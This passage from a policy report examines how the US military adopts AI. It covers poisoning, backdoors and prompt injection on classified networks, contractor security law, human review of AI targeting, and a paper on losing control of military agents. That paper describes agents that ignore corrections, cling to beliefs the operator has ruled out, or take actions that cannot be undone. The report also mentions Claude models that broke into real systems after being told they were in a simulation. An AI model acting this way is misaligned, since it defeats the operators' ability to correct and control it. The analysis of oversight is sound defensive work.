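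This reply works well against leaks and theft of the military copy, but much less well against poisoning, because a backdoor inside the model enters the isolated network with it. A fully military model would avoid some of the untraceable data, but it would be expensive and probably less capable. Khlaaf and colleagues admit that it would still make errors and reveal training data through its answers.

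Defenders can also point out that armed forces already run commercial operating systems without having checked every line of code. But the comparison is limited, because engineers with the source code can read a suspicious function, while nobody can yet read a model's weights and list its triggers. The traceability objection is therefore strongest where an answer goes unchecked, as when a commander relies on a model's summary of reports that no one else has read. It matters less where analysts can compare each answer with independent evidence, such as a recent photograph of the supposed target.

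### Separation by classification level

The Pentagon keeps unclassified, secret and top-secret information on separate networks. Information can move up to a more secret network fairly easily but needs a review before it moves down. Technicians can therefore copy a commercial model onto the secret network, but must keep its prompts, answers and logs there. If they fine-tune the model on secret reports, the new weights are secret too and cannot go back to the supplier. The supplier also cannot switch off a local copy remotely.

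Hostile text crosses this boundary along with the intelligence. Analysts collect intercepted messages, captured files and foreign websites because an adversary wrote them, and any of these can contain an injected instruction or a trigger. Updates also have to cross, and some model file formats can carry program code that runs when a computer loads the file, which makes a "model serialization attack" possible. Security staff can reduce this risk by accepting only formats that store numbers and not code, and by first opening each file on a computer disconnected from the network.

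Separating a network also does little to control who sees which secrets within it. People with a secret clearance are not all allowed to see every secret, and a chatbot connected to all the databases could reveal information to a user who should not have it. Instructing the model not to disclose secrets is a weak defence, because a carefully written prompt may override the instruction. It is safer for ordinary software to check the user's permissions before retrieving a document, since the model cannot reveal a document it never received in training or in use.

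### Security policy and contractor standards

Congress addressed these attacks in the annual defence act, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The table lists the act's main deadlines. The Pentagon need not publish its reports to congressional committees, so a lack of public confirmation does not prove that it missed a deadline.

| Section | Requirement | Deadline | Public record |
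|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Department-wide AI security policy | 16 June 2026 | No clear confirmation |
| 1512 | Report to the armed services committees | 31 August 2026 | Still due in early August; no clear confirmation since |
| 1513 | Progress update to Congress | 16 June 2026 | No clear confirmation |
| 1513 | Security framework and contract rules | None | Framework still unfinished after the June deadline |
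| 1532 | Removal of DeepSeek and High Flyer systems | 17 January 2026 | Ban in force; no clear account of the removal |

The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a policy that covers a system's whole life and names prompt injection, jailbreaks, model extraction, tampering, data leakage, serialization attacks and supply chain attacks. The policy must also set standards for testing and monitoring and requirements for staff training. The section also requires a report that identifies gaps and assesses the risk from both authorized AI software and AI software that staff use without permission.

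The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* noted three weeks before the August deadline that the Pentagon still owed the report. The Pentagon has made some progress on training. Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*, describes plans that a senior official presented in November. These plans fit the aims of section 1512 but don't show that the wider policy exists.

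The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) orders the Pentagon to create a framework of cyber and physical security standards for companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it. The framework must address data poisoning, tampering, insider threats and theft, and must cover weights, source code and training data. Its strictest requirements should give the most capable systems protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's most sensitive networks. If the Pentagon carries this out, it could gain some of the access to suppliers' security that ordinary buyers lack. The section does not require suppliers to prove that their training data has not been poisoned, which nobody yet knows how to do.

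The law also requires the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) contrasts this test with the January strategy, which put speed first, and suggests that Congress may have to press for a rigorous analysis. A supplier that must secure its buildings and vet its staff before delivery will struggle to meet a 30-day target for fielding new models. But stolen weights cannot be recalled, so a delay of some weeks may be justified for the most capable systems.

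Progress depends partly on an older scheme, because Section 1513 tells the Pentagon to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* notes that CMMC began with the defence act for fiscal 2020 and took years to come into effect. On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon suspended CMMC's second phase, which was due to start on 10 November, and began a review meant to cut paperwork while preserving security.

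Elevate's *AI Framework for CMMC*, a guide from a compliance consultancy, explains that the suspended phase would have required outside assessments. Contractors must still assess themselves against 110 security requirements, and the government can pursue them for false statements. Self-assessment is a weak check on AI suppliers in particular, because the Pentagon most needs the framework where it cannot check suppliers' security itself.

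Reporting rules could fill part of the gap. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October proposal for new reporting requirements on large AI contractors. The House Armed Services Committee has also proposed a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

### The ban on DeepSeek and similar systems

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532* bans AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the investment firm behind it (High Flyer), and organisations that High Flyer owns, funds or supports. The Pentagon had 30 days to remove these systems, and contractors may not use them on its contracts. The secretary can grant waivers for research, testing, military operations and mission-critical work.

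For other companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, the section only requires the secretary to consider excluding systems that pose a national security risk. GLM-5.2, the downloadable Chinese model that CAISI tested, is therefore not banned automatically. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) overstates the requirement by describing it as a prohibition on systems from these countries.

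Purchasing rules may not yet reflect the ban. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* contains new rules on prohibited sources. The memorandum that introduces it lists the laws being implemented but does not mention section 1532. The law still binds contractors directly, and the Pentagon may have issued separate instructions, but a contractor that relied only on the memorandum could miss the ban.

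U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6604* set a parallel ban for intelligence agencies, with initial standards due within 60 days. Civilian agencies followed later, under an order that the Department of Homeland Security made in late July and published in October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*.

Udinmwen (2026) observes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that finding every copy is difficult because other companies build products on DeepSeek's models. Anyone can download the weights, fine-tune them and sell the result under a new name. It is also unclear whether the words "developed by" cover an American model trained partly on DeepSeek's answers. Buyers can ask suppliers to declare which base model they used, but testing the finished product may not reveal a false declaration.

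The ban removes suppliers that a foreign government could pressure into planting a backdoor or handing over users' data, but it does not protect against an adversary who poisons web pages that American developers collect or sends a hostile document to an American model.

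## Human supervision of model outputs and agents

The person who reads a model's summary is usually the last safeguard against distortion by a hostile document or an ordinary mistake. The Pentagon relies heavily on this safeguard. A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using AI lawfully. The protection this gives depends on what the person can check and how much time they have.

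### A recommendation is not a weapon

Directive 3000.09 does not cover decision support systems, which only inform or recommend a decision that a person formally makes. Suppose a model ranks thirty buildings and an officer orders a cruise missile strike on the first. The missile needs no senior review because a person chose its coordinates, and neither does the model because it is not a weapon. Yet the model may have influenced the choice of building more than anyone did.

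Legal review has a similar gap. Lawyers have not settled whether decision support software needs a new Article 36 review when the supplier updates or replaces the model, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website.

CSIS would redefine an autonomous weapon to include any software that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A program that assigned targets to a group of drones by itself would need the same reviews as an autonomous munition. But the new definition would exclude a program whose recommendations a person approves one by one, even if each approval took ten seconds. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours smaller changes, and notes that it is unclear how the Pentagon's directive would classify AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders.

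A separate rule for decision support could regulate how people approve its outputs, for example by requiring the reviewer to see the original evidence. The scope of such a rule is hard to set, since maps and weather forecasts also affect who gets attacked. Limiting it to software that identifies, describes or ranks possible targets would exclude most tools of that kind. Officers would still have to report when they started using a general chatbot to identify, describe or rank targets.

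### One report on its way to a strike

Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, made with the AI Now Institute, follows a fictional attack in which algorithms flag twelve sites of unusual activity in a month. One is a disused community centre that unmarked trucks have visited. Suppose the intelligence chatbot summarises forty overnight reports, and one concerns such a building. According to the report, a source of unknown reliability saw men carry long crates inside and thought they might contain rockets. The chatbot's summary reads: "Rockets were delivered to the community centre on Monday." Another program combines the summary with satellite images and puts the building third on a list of recommended targets.

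The list then reaches a commander. In a hypothetical scenario from The Cove, the commander receives a recommendation from an ally's model at 02:47, with a confidence score of 0.94, and has 90 seconds to decide. The legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. An allied intelligence team that the commander has never met has spent sixteen hours studying the target's movements.

| Person | What they have | What they can verify | What they cannot easily verify |
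|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the report | The source's account | What the source said, and the source's record | What the crates contain |
| Intelligence officer | The summary and all forty reports | Each sentence of the summary, given enough time | The source's account |
| Target analyst | The summary, images and ranked list | The location, the date of the images and nearby civilian buildings | Doubts that the summary left out, and the reasons for the ranking |
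| Legal officer | The target file | Whether a strike would be lawful if the file is correct | Whether the file is correct |
| Commander | The recommendation, the score and legal advice | Whether staff completed the required steps | Almost everything else, in 90 seconds |

The intelligence officer is the last person who has both the summary and the reports. If that officer does not compare them, everyone afterwards can follow the procedure and still approve the wrong target. Engineers could reduce this risk by attaching the original sentence, its date and the source's reliability rating to the target, so that they stay visible at every step.

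The confidence score does not account for errors in the summary. Suppose that 94 of every 100 sites with a score of 0.94 are military targets when the information given to the program is correct. If the summary has an 80% chance of being correct, and a false summary means that the site is not a military target, the probability that the site is a military target is 0.94 × 0.8, or about 75%, but the commander sees only the 0.94.

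The Cove suggests five procedures for units to try:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the name of the model and the origin of the data, and the commander acknowledges each.
- Staff flag recommendations that rely on suspect data or a recently updated model.
- A second person must approve strikes above a set level of risk.
- The legal officer asks five standard questions, starting with whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful.
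- After the strike, the unit records which model it used and what it checked.

These drafts have no trial results. The question about independent evidence is probably the most useful, because somebody has to go back to the reports to answer it, but nobody can do that properly in 30 seconds unless an analyst has done the work beforehand. The commander can also refuse or wait. A mobile missile launcher may leave within minutes, but a 90-second limit is hard to justify for a building that will still be there tomorrow.

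### How many errors reviewers let through

If a share *e* of a model's recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch a share *c* of those errors, they approve wrong recommendations in *e*(1 − *c*) of all cases. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, reviewers who catch 80% of the errors approve 4 of them, while reviewers who catch 30% approve 14. For the less careful reviewers to approve only 4, developers would have to cut the model's error rate from 2% to less than 0.6%.

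A second reviewer helps most when they work independently of the first. If two independent reviewers each catch 80% of errors, only 4% of errors would get past both. But if both rely on the same misleading summary, the second might catch just 30% of the errors the first missed, and 14% would get through.

Faster targeting can increase the number of wrong targets approved, even if AI lowers the error rate of proposals. Suppose that a staff without AI proposes 100 targets a day, of which 5% are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. They approve one wrong target a day. With AI, the staff proposes 1,000 targets a day and only 2% are wrong, but hurried reviewers catch 30% of the errors, so they approve 14 wrong targets a day. Because the faster staff completes ten days of strikes in one, it is fairer to compare its 14 wrong targets with the 10 that the slower staff would approve over ten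 days. This difference is much smaller but still favours the slower staff.

An army can measure *c* by planting known errors in an exercise and counting how many the reviewers catch. About 80 planted errors would give an estimate accurate to within ten percentage points. If errors make up 2% of the recommendations, as in the example, the exercise needs 4,000 recommendations. Planting errors more densely would save time but would probably make the estimate too high.

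### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lower the share of errors that reviewers catch. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had reliable instruments and an automated aid that was usually right, while others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, against 97% for those without it. If targeting staff behaved the same way and 2% of a system's recommendations were wrong, the wrong recommendations they approved would make up 0.82% of the total instead of 0.06%. Because the experiment used students in a simulator rather than trained officers, it is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size in a headquarters.

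In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a security task. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from a person or an AI, and could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make officers trust a model too much. The participants were members of the public, so armed forces would need to repeat the experiment with their own staff.

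Reviewers also get worse at finding errors when errors are rare. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe et al., 2005) tested people looking for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners* (2013) found the same pattern among security staff. Better models could therefore make their supervisors less effective. If a model's error rate falls from 2% to 1% but reviewers' catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, reviewers approve errors in 0.4% of cases both before and after the change.

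Evidence from real targeting is harder to interpret. The Cove discusses Lavender, the Israeli system that produced lists of suspected militants in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 that the military relied heavily on these lists, and officers reportedly approved recommendations after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military rejected the magazine's figures as baseless and described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence. If the 20-second figure is accurate, the approving officers could not have checked the recommendations thoroughly. That would not prove automation bias, however, because they might have been confirming work that others had already checked.

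Training may help if it teaches people where a particular system fails. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quoted by Oliverio, argues that good testing also helps operators understand a system's strengths and limits. But by April 2026, the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan for responsible AI.

### Maven in the Iran war

The war with Iran was the first large test of this kind of supervision with generative models in the system. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System. After a month, the total had reached 13,000. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior US officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important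 targets and help choose weapons. In March, the Pentagon made Maven a programme of record, which gives it a permanent place in the budget.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. Reviewers could have spent longer on each target, since many officers worked in parallel and staff could have prepared targets before the war. The Pentagon has not published how long reviewers spent on each target or how many recommendations they rejected. Without the number of rejections, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews had any effect.

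Supporters argue that people alone cannot keep up with the data. CSIS makes this argument about future wars with thousands of drones, and adds that armed forces need to systematically evaluate how the software behaves and fails. Speed can also save lives if it lets a force destroy a missile launcher before the launcher fires. Critics answer that a long list of targets is not a strategy. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Other former officials said the AI systems had largely performed as programmed, but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

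At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* accepts that AI sped up the campaign in Iran but argues that analysts must know when to question AI recommendations.

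The role of language models in the strikes is only partly known. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government admitted, in a lawsuit over a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's company, that Grok supported the strikes. NOTUS adds that Claude reportedly helped to organise the first day's attacks. But Maven also contains databases, maps and image classifiers, so a target that passed through Maven did not necessarily pass through a language model.

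### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike, which used a Tomahawk cruise missile. The building had once been part of the military base next door, which US forces were attacking. Officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post (2026) also reported a probable intelligence error. A legal analysis in Just Security explains that the school shared a block with buildings used by the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which were lawful targets.

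The number of deaths is disputed. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to Egypt Independent, while the headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) gives a figure of 123 schoolchildren.

The Pentagon has been slow to explain what happened. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. More than 120 days later, the AP found that there was still no final public account. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official told Egypt Independent that the delay since then was due to the need to examine failures that went back years and involved several stages of the process. The Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November.

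Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. If this account is right, people overrode a caution from the software instead of trusting it too much, so the failure was not simple automation bias. The failure also shows that displaying a warning is not enough. A system could hold back any target whose intelligence is older than a set limit until a named person has rechecked it, though commanders would need a way to override this in an emergency.

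The role of AI is disputed. IBTimes UK reports that an unreleased Pentagon review cited three contributing factors: outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Maven. The article's headline goes further, saying that the Pentagon blames the AI system. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Both positions could be partly right, because Maven may have processed the record correctly while the pace it made possible left people less time to notice that the record was old.

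Nobody has shown publicly that a language model read, summarised or ranked the Minab target. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). An outdated record could just as easily have misled an officer using a paper map. The strike is therefore strong evidence that human approval can fail at high speed, but it is not yet evidence about language models. To determine whether a language model was involved, investigators would need logs of which programs handled the target, what each produced and what the reviewers saw.

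### Supervising agents

A reviewer can reject a bad summary before anyone acts on it, but an agent may take dozens of steps before a person checks them, and some may be impossible to undo. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes six ways people can lose control of military agents. The table gives an example of each and the paper's main remedy for it.

| Failure | Example | Proposed remedy |
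|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | An agent told to "secure the data" deletes it | Compare the agent's reading of orders with the operator's meaning before deployment, including when an enemy has planted false information |
| Correction absorption | An agent acknowledges a new order but carries on almost as before | Measure how far behaviour changes after each correction |
| Belief resistance | An agent keeps treating a farm as a depot after the operator has ruled it out | Show the agent's confidence and evidence, make it defer to the operator, and reset its beliefs if necessary |
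| Commitment irreversibility | Many small, authorised steps add up to a result that nobody can undo | Set a budget for irreversible actions, after which a person must give new permission |
| State divergence | An operator gives an order based on where a drone was an hour ago | Require regular status reports, and allow only reversible actions if one is missed |
| Cascade severance | One compromised agent makes the others suspicious, until none follows corrections | Have agents report anomalies to people, and isolate the affected agents |

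Several of the remedies are numerical. To measure correction absorption, testers divide the change in an agent's behaviour by the change the operator intended. If an agent is told to move all its cameras away from a site and moves only 40% of them, it scores 0.4. Sahoo would require at least 0.9 for large corrections, such as ending a mission, and 0.6 for moderate ones. Under the irreversibility budget, each action gets a score between 0 and 1, and the agent must stop and ask when the total reaches the commander's limit.

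The paper converts all six measures to a scale from 0 to 1 and takes the lowest, rather than the average, as a "Control Quality Score", so that five good results cannot hide one serious failure. An agent operates normally above 0.8 and gets closer monitoring between 0.6 and 0.8. Between 0.4 and 0.6 it may take only reversible actions. Below 0.4 it needs explicit permission for each action, and below 0.2 it switches to a preset safe behaviour. Software outside the agent enforces these limits, so the agent cannot bypass them through its own reasoning.

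Sahoo illustrates the system with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds them false sensor data and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells the drones to ignore the false target, but one drone only partly complies. The score drops to 0.58, and all eight lose permission for irreversible actions. The commander resets that drone's beliefs, and by minute 45 the score has risen to 0.86.

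This is a worked example with made-up numbers, and the paper reports no field test. The figures also conflict with the paper's formula. By minute 28, the drones' budget measure has fallen to 0.71, and budget use can only accumulate. The overall score therefore cannot recover to 0.86 unless the commander grants a new budget, which the example does not mention. The same formula would restrict an agent to reversible actions once it had used 40% of its budget, so it could never use the rest. Designers could fix both problems, but these errors show why the thresholds need trials before anyone relies on them.

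Requiring the agent to defer to its operator is a more fundamental problem, because operators can be wrong. An agent that always accepted its operator's account could repeat the mistake of the Claude models that broke into real systems after testers told them they were in a simulation. Sahoo leaves operator error to a separate layer of monitoring.

Supervision also takes time. Eight drones that each report every 15 minutes produce 32 status reports an hour, and a commander with ten such groups would receive 320. The paper acknowledges this workload and suggests studying whether AI could do the routine monitoring, but that AI would also need supervision. An enemy could also trigger the safeguards by planting odd data, so that the agents restrict themselves during an attack. Sahoo calls this "denial-of-governance" and recommends keeping the exact thresholds secret and varying them.

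Of the six remedies, the irreversibility budget looks the easiest to adopt now, because engineers can count the messages an agent has sent or the files it has deleted without knowing what it believes. They still need a sound list of irreversible actions, and ordinary actions can combine in unexpected ways. An army could test the budget in an exercise by feeding false data to two sets of agents, only one of which has the limit, and comparing the damage and the number of interrupted missions.

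### The overdue revision of Directive 3000.09

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. No revised directive had been made public by 5 December, so the January 2023 version is still the latest public text. The Pentagon cleared that version for public release, but it could have completed a new one without publishing it. It is therefore unknown whether a revision would cover decision support or agents.

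CSIS notes that the memorandum requires AI systems themselves, not only the munitions they direct, to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor the results and take corrective action. A directive written on that basis could cover agents. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official and co-wrote the paper on the aircraft experiment, told NOTUS that the current text was meant to adapt to new technology. He was not very worried about the revision, but he wanted Congress to put the central role of human decisions about force into law. Senator Ruben Gallego feared that the Pentagon would change its policy too quickly and asked it to explain what it was considering.

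The Pentagon has also changed its targeting doctrine, the guidance staff follow when choosing what to attack. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language article from Russia's state news agency that relays Western reporting, says that people initiate actions under the current rules. The new doctrine reportedly describes a possible move to AI systems that initiate actions under human control, and suggests that the speed of future wars may require full autonomy. A rival power's state agency is a weak source for this, but a spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff confirmed to the media that the doctrine had changed.

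Just Security also calls for the revision to settle a question about weapons. If a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, the current text does not make clear whether the drones may hunt them one by one as a target the commander has already selected. A clearer definition would help in that case but would do little for decision support. Even if the Pentagon adopted CSIS's broader definition, a strike like the one on Minab could fall outside it, because officers at Central Command had created the coordinates themselves.

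## How the US executive approves models for military use

Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons. The approval rules for most other military AI, including chatbots that summarise intelligence, come from presidential memoranda and Pentagon strategy papers, which a new president or defense secretary can replace without a vote in Congress. President Biden's October 2024 rules listed sensitive uses of AI and set safeguards for them. Between January and June 2026, the Trump administration replaced those rules with general standards, a target for deploying new models quickly, and a voluntary review of the most capable models before release.

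### Memorandum 25 and its framework

Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024. The White House set out its detailed rules in the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which applied to AI in national security systems. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes these as government information systems that handle intelligence, codebreaking or the command of forces, or that form an integral part of a weapon. The framework would have covered the intelligence chatbot, while an ordinary office chatbot would usually have come under separate guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office.

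The framework prohibited nine kinds of use. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. They also had to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Some of the prohibitions allowed a use under certain conditions. For example, AI could estimate civilian casualties before a strike if testers had examined it rigorously and trained staff oversaw it. An intelligence report based solely on AI outputs needed a warning to that effect.

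A second list covered "high-impact" uses, in which an AI output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, human rights or safety, among other things. Agencies had to check every existing or planned use against this definition. The framework presumed that certain uses met it, such as classifying somebody as a suspected terrorist or using AI alone to produce finished intelligence. Ranking buildings for a strike was not on the list, though the general definition would probably have covered it. The term "principal basis" left room for argument, because a headquarters could say its decisions rested on an officer's judgement even if the officer had read only the chatbot's summary.

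Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to:

- assess the risks in writing, and give up the use if its benefits did not meaningfully outweigh them
- document the origin and quality of the training data, or get a description from the supplier
- test the system in a realistic setting and, where practicable, have people outside the development team evaluate it
- train operators on the system's limits and take steps against automation bias
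- make clear who was accountable, monitor the system and review it periodically

An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these safeguards for up to a year at a time, for instance if applying the safeguard would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer could not delegate this power and had to report each waiver to the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days. The Pentagon also had to publish the number of its waivers every year. Breaking Defense (2024) concluded that the policy regulated sensitive uses more than it banned them.

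Agencies had 180 days to comply, so the safeguards took effect in April 2025, three months after President Trump returned to office. Little is known publicly about how well agencies followed them. When GAO surveyed ten Pentagon AI projects that summer, four had not identified their operational risks, but the framework may not have applied to all four.

### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War's strategy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, treats many approval steps as obstacles. It requires the CDAO to arrange deliveries with suppliers so that the latest models can enter service within 30 days of public release. The ability to meet this schedule is a primary criterion for buying models. Officials can still reject a model, because the strategy does not order the department to field every new one.

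A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. The strategy lists authorizations to operate, testing, certification and contracting among the "blockers" it wants to eliminate. Its wording seems to let the board waive the senior review of autonomous weapons, because that review comes from a Pentagon directive. The board cannot lift the ban on DeepSeek, which is in a statute. Unlike the 2024 framework, the strategy does not require anyone to publish a count of waivers.

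The framework was still formally in force in January, and it allowed only chief AI officers to waive safeguards. A Pentagon board has no evident authority to set aside a presidential rule, and the strategy did not explain how the board and the rule were meant to work together. This conflict lasted until June.

The strategy also calls for faster "reciprocity", where one organisation accepts another's authorization to operate instead of repeating the work. This makes sense when two headquarters run the same model in the same way. It is riskier if one of them has connected the model to a database of secret reports, because the earlier authorization did not cover that connection.

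The same official now oversees much of the testing and fielding of models. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's guide for contractors, describes a companion memorandum that made the under secretary for research and engineering the Pentagon's only chief technology officer. The under secretary leads a group that includes the CDAO, which deploys the models, and the Test Resource Management Center, and also sets up the Barrier Removal Board. The director of operational test and evaluation is outside the group, so some independent testing remains, but the under secretary faces pressure to deploy quickly and also has a good deal of control over the checks.

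The strategy's measures of success add to that pressure. It requires the CDAO to track how fast projects deploy, how much people use them and how they affect missions, but not how often they make errors. Future funding will depend mainly on usage and mission effect. A chatbot that answers quickly but often omits source warnings could therefore score well until somebody notices the effect on a mission.

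The strategy's best-known sentence ranks the risk of "imperfect alignment", or models not fully doing what people intend, below the risk of moving too slowly. The strategy gives no estimate of either risk. Defense One points out that the Biden administration's 2023 strategy also called for adopting commercial frontier models quickly. The deadline, the board and the explicit ranking of the two risks were new.

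### The executive order on frontier models

The administration became more cautious about frontier models in the spring. In April, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had strong hacking abilities. Officials drafted an executive order in May but shelved it, and Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. Some officials had publicly compared their plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. But both the draft and the final order ruled out mandatory licensing.

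Under the White House's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the government creates a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that the May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

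The details were due within 60 days, and the administration finished them in early August but did not publish them. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that the order does not require publication. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports, citing people briefed at the White House, that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The document doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. Because the first condition excludes open models, a downloadable model like GLM-5.2 would not be reviewed, regardless of its hacking ability. Several officials take part in each review, and developers must log who uses the model during the review.

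Conner (2026) noted on 13 October that the public still did not know which models the arrangement covered or who had access to it (*The Many Open Questions*). In November, The Information reported that the administration was still withholding information about the arrangement (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

The review tests models' hacking ability and does not approve them for military use. A model could do well on the tests and still leave source warnings out of intelligence summaries. A "covered" label does not stop the Pentagon from deploying a model or add safeguards to the deployment.

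The review could still give military testers more time. Suppose a developer gives the government a model 30 days before trusted partners get it, releases it publicly two weeks after that, and the Pentagon deploys it 30 days after the public release. The government will have had the model for 74 days, more than twice the strategy's 30. Pentagon testers could use the extra 44 days only if the review gives them access, which is uncertain because Axios reports that the review limits which employees can use the model.

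### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that rejected licensing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew the models from the public altogether, perhaps because a company cannot easily check every user's nationality. Public access resumed on 1 July.

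Officials apparently acted after Amazon reported a jailbreak, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The article calls the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold and came after customers had started using the models. It adds that the government's dispute with Anthropic makes the motive hard to judge.

On 26 June, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls the arrangement involuntary preapproval, so two think tanks with different politics interpret it the same way.

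Their description fits how companies behave better than it fits the law. A developer can still legally release a model without a review, but it now knows the government may force it to withdraw the model. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and objects mainly to the lack of rules, disclosure and judicial review. The episode also complicates the Pentagon's 30-day schedule, which starts at public release, because another part of the government can now delay that release.

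### Memorandum 11 and the old safeguards compared

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It sets out the policy under four headings. "Adoption" means getting frontier models to staff without delay, and "adaptation" means adjusting commercial or open-source products to the mission. "Assurance" covers testing, security and control, including a ban on supplier interference. "Accountability" covers civil liberties and the duties of commanders. The memorandum rescinds Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", which includes the 2024 framework.

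| Safeguard | Memorandum 25 and its framework | Memorandum 11 |
|---|---|---|
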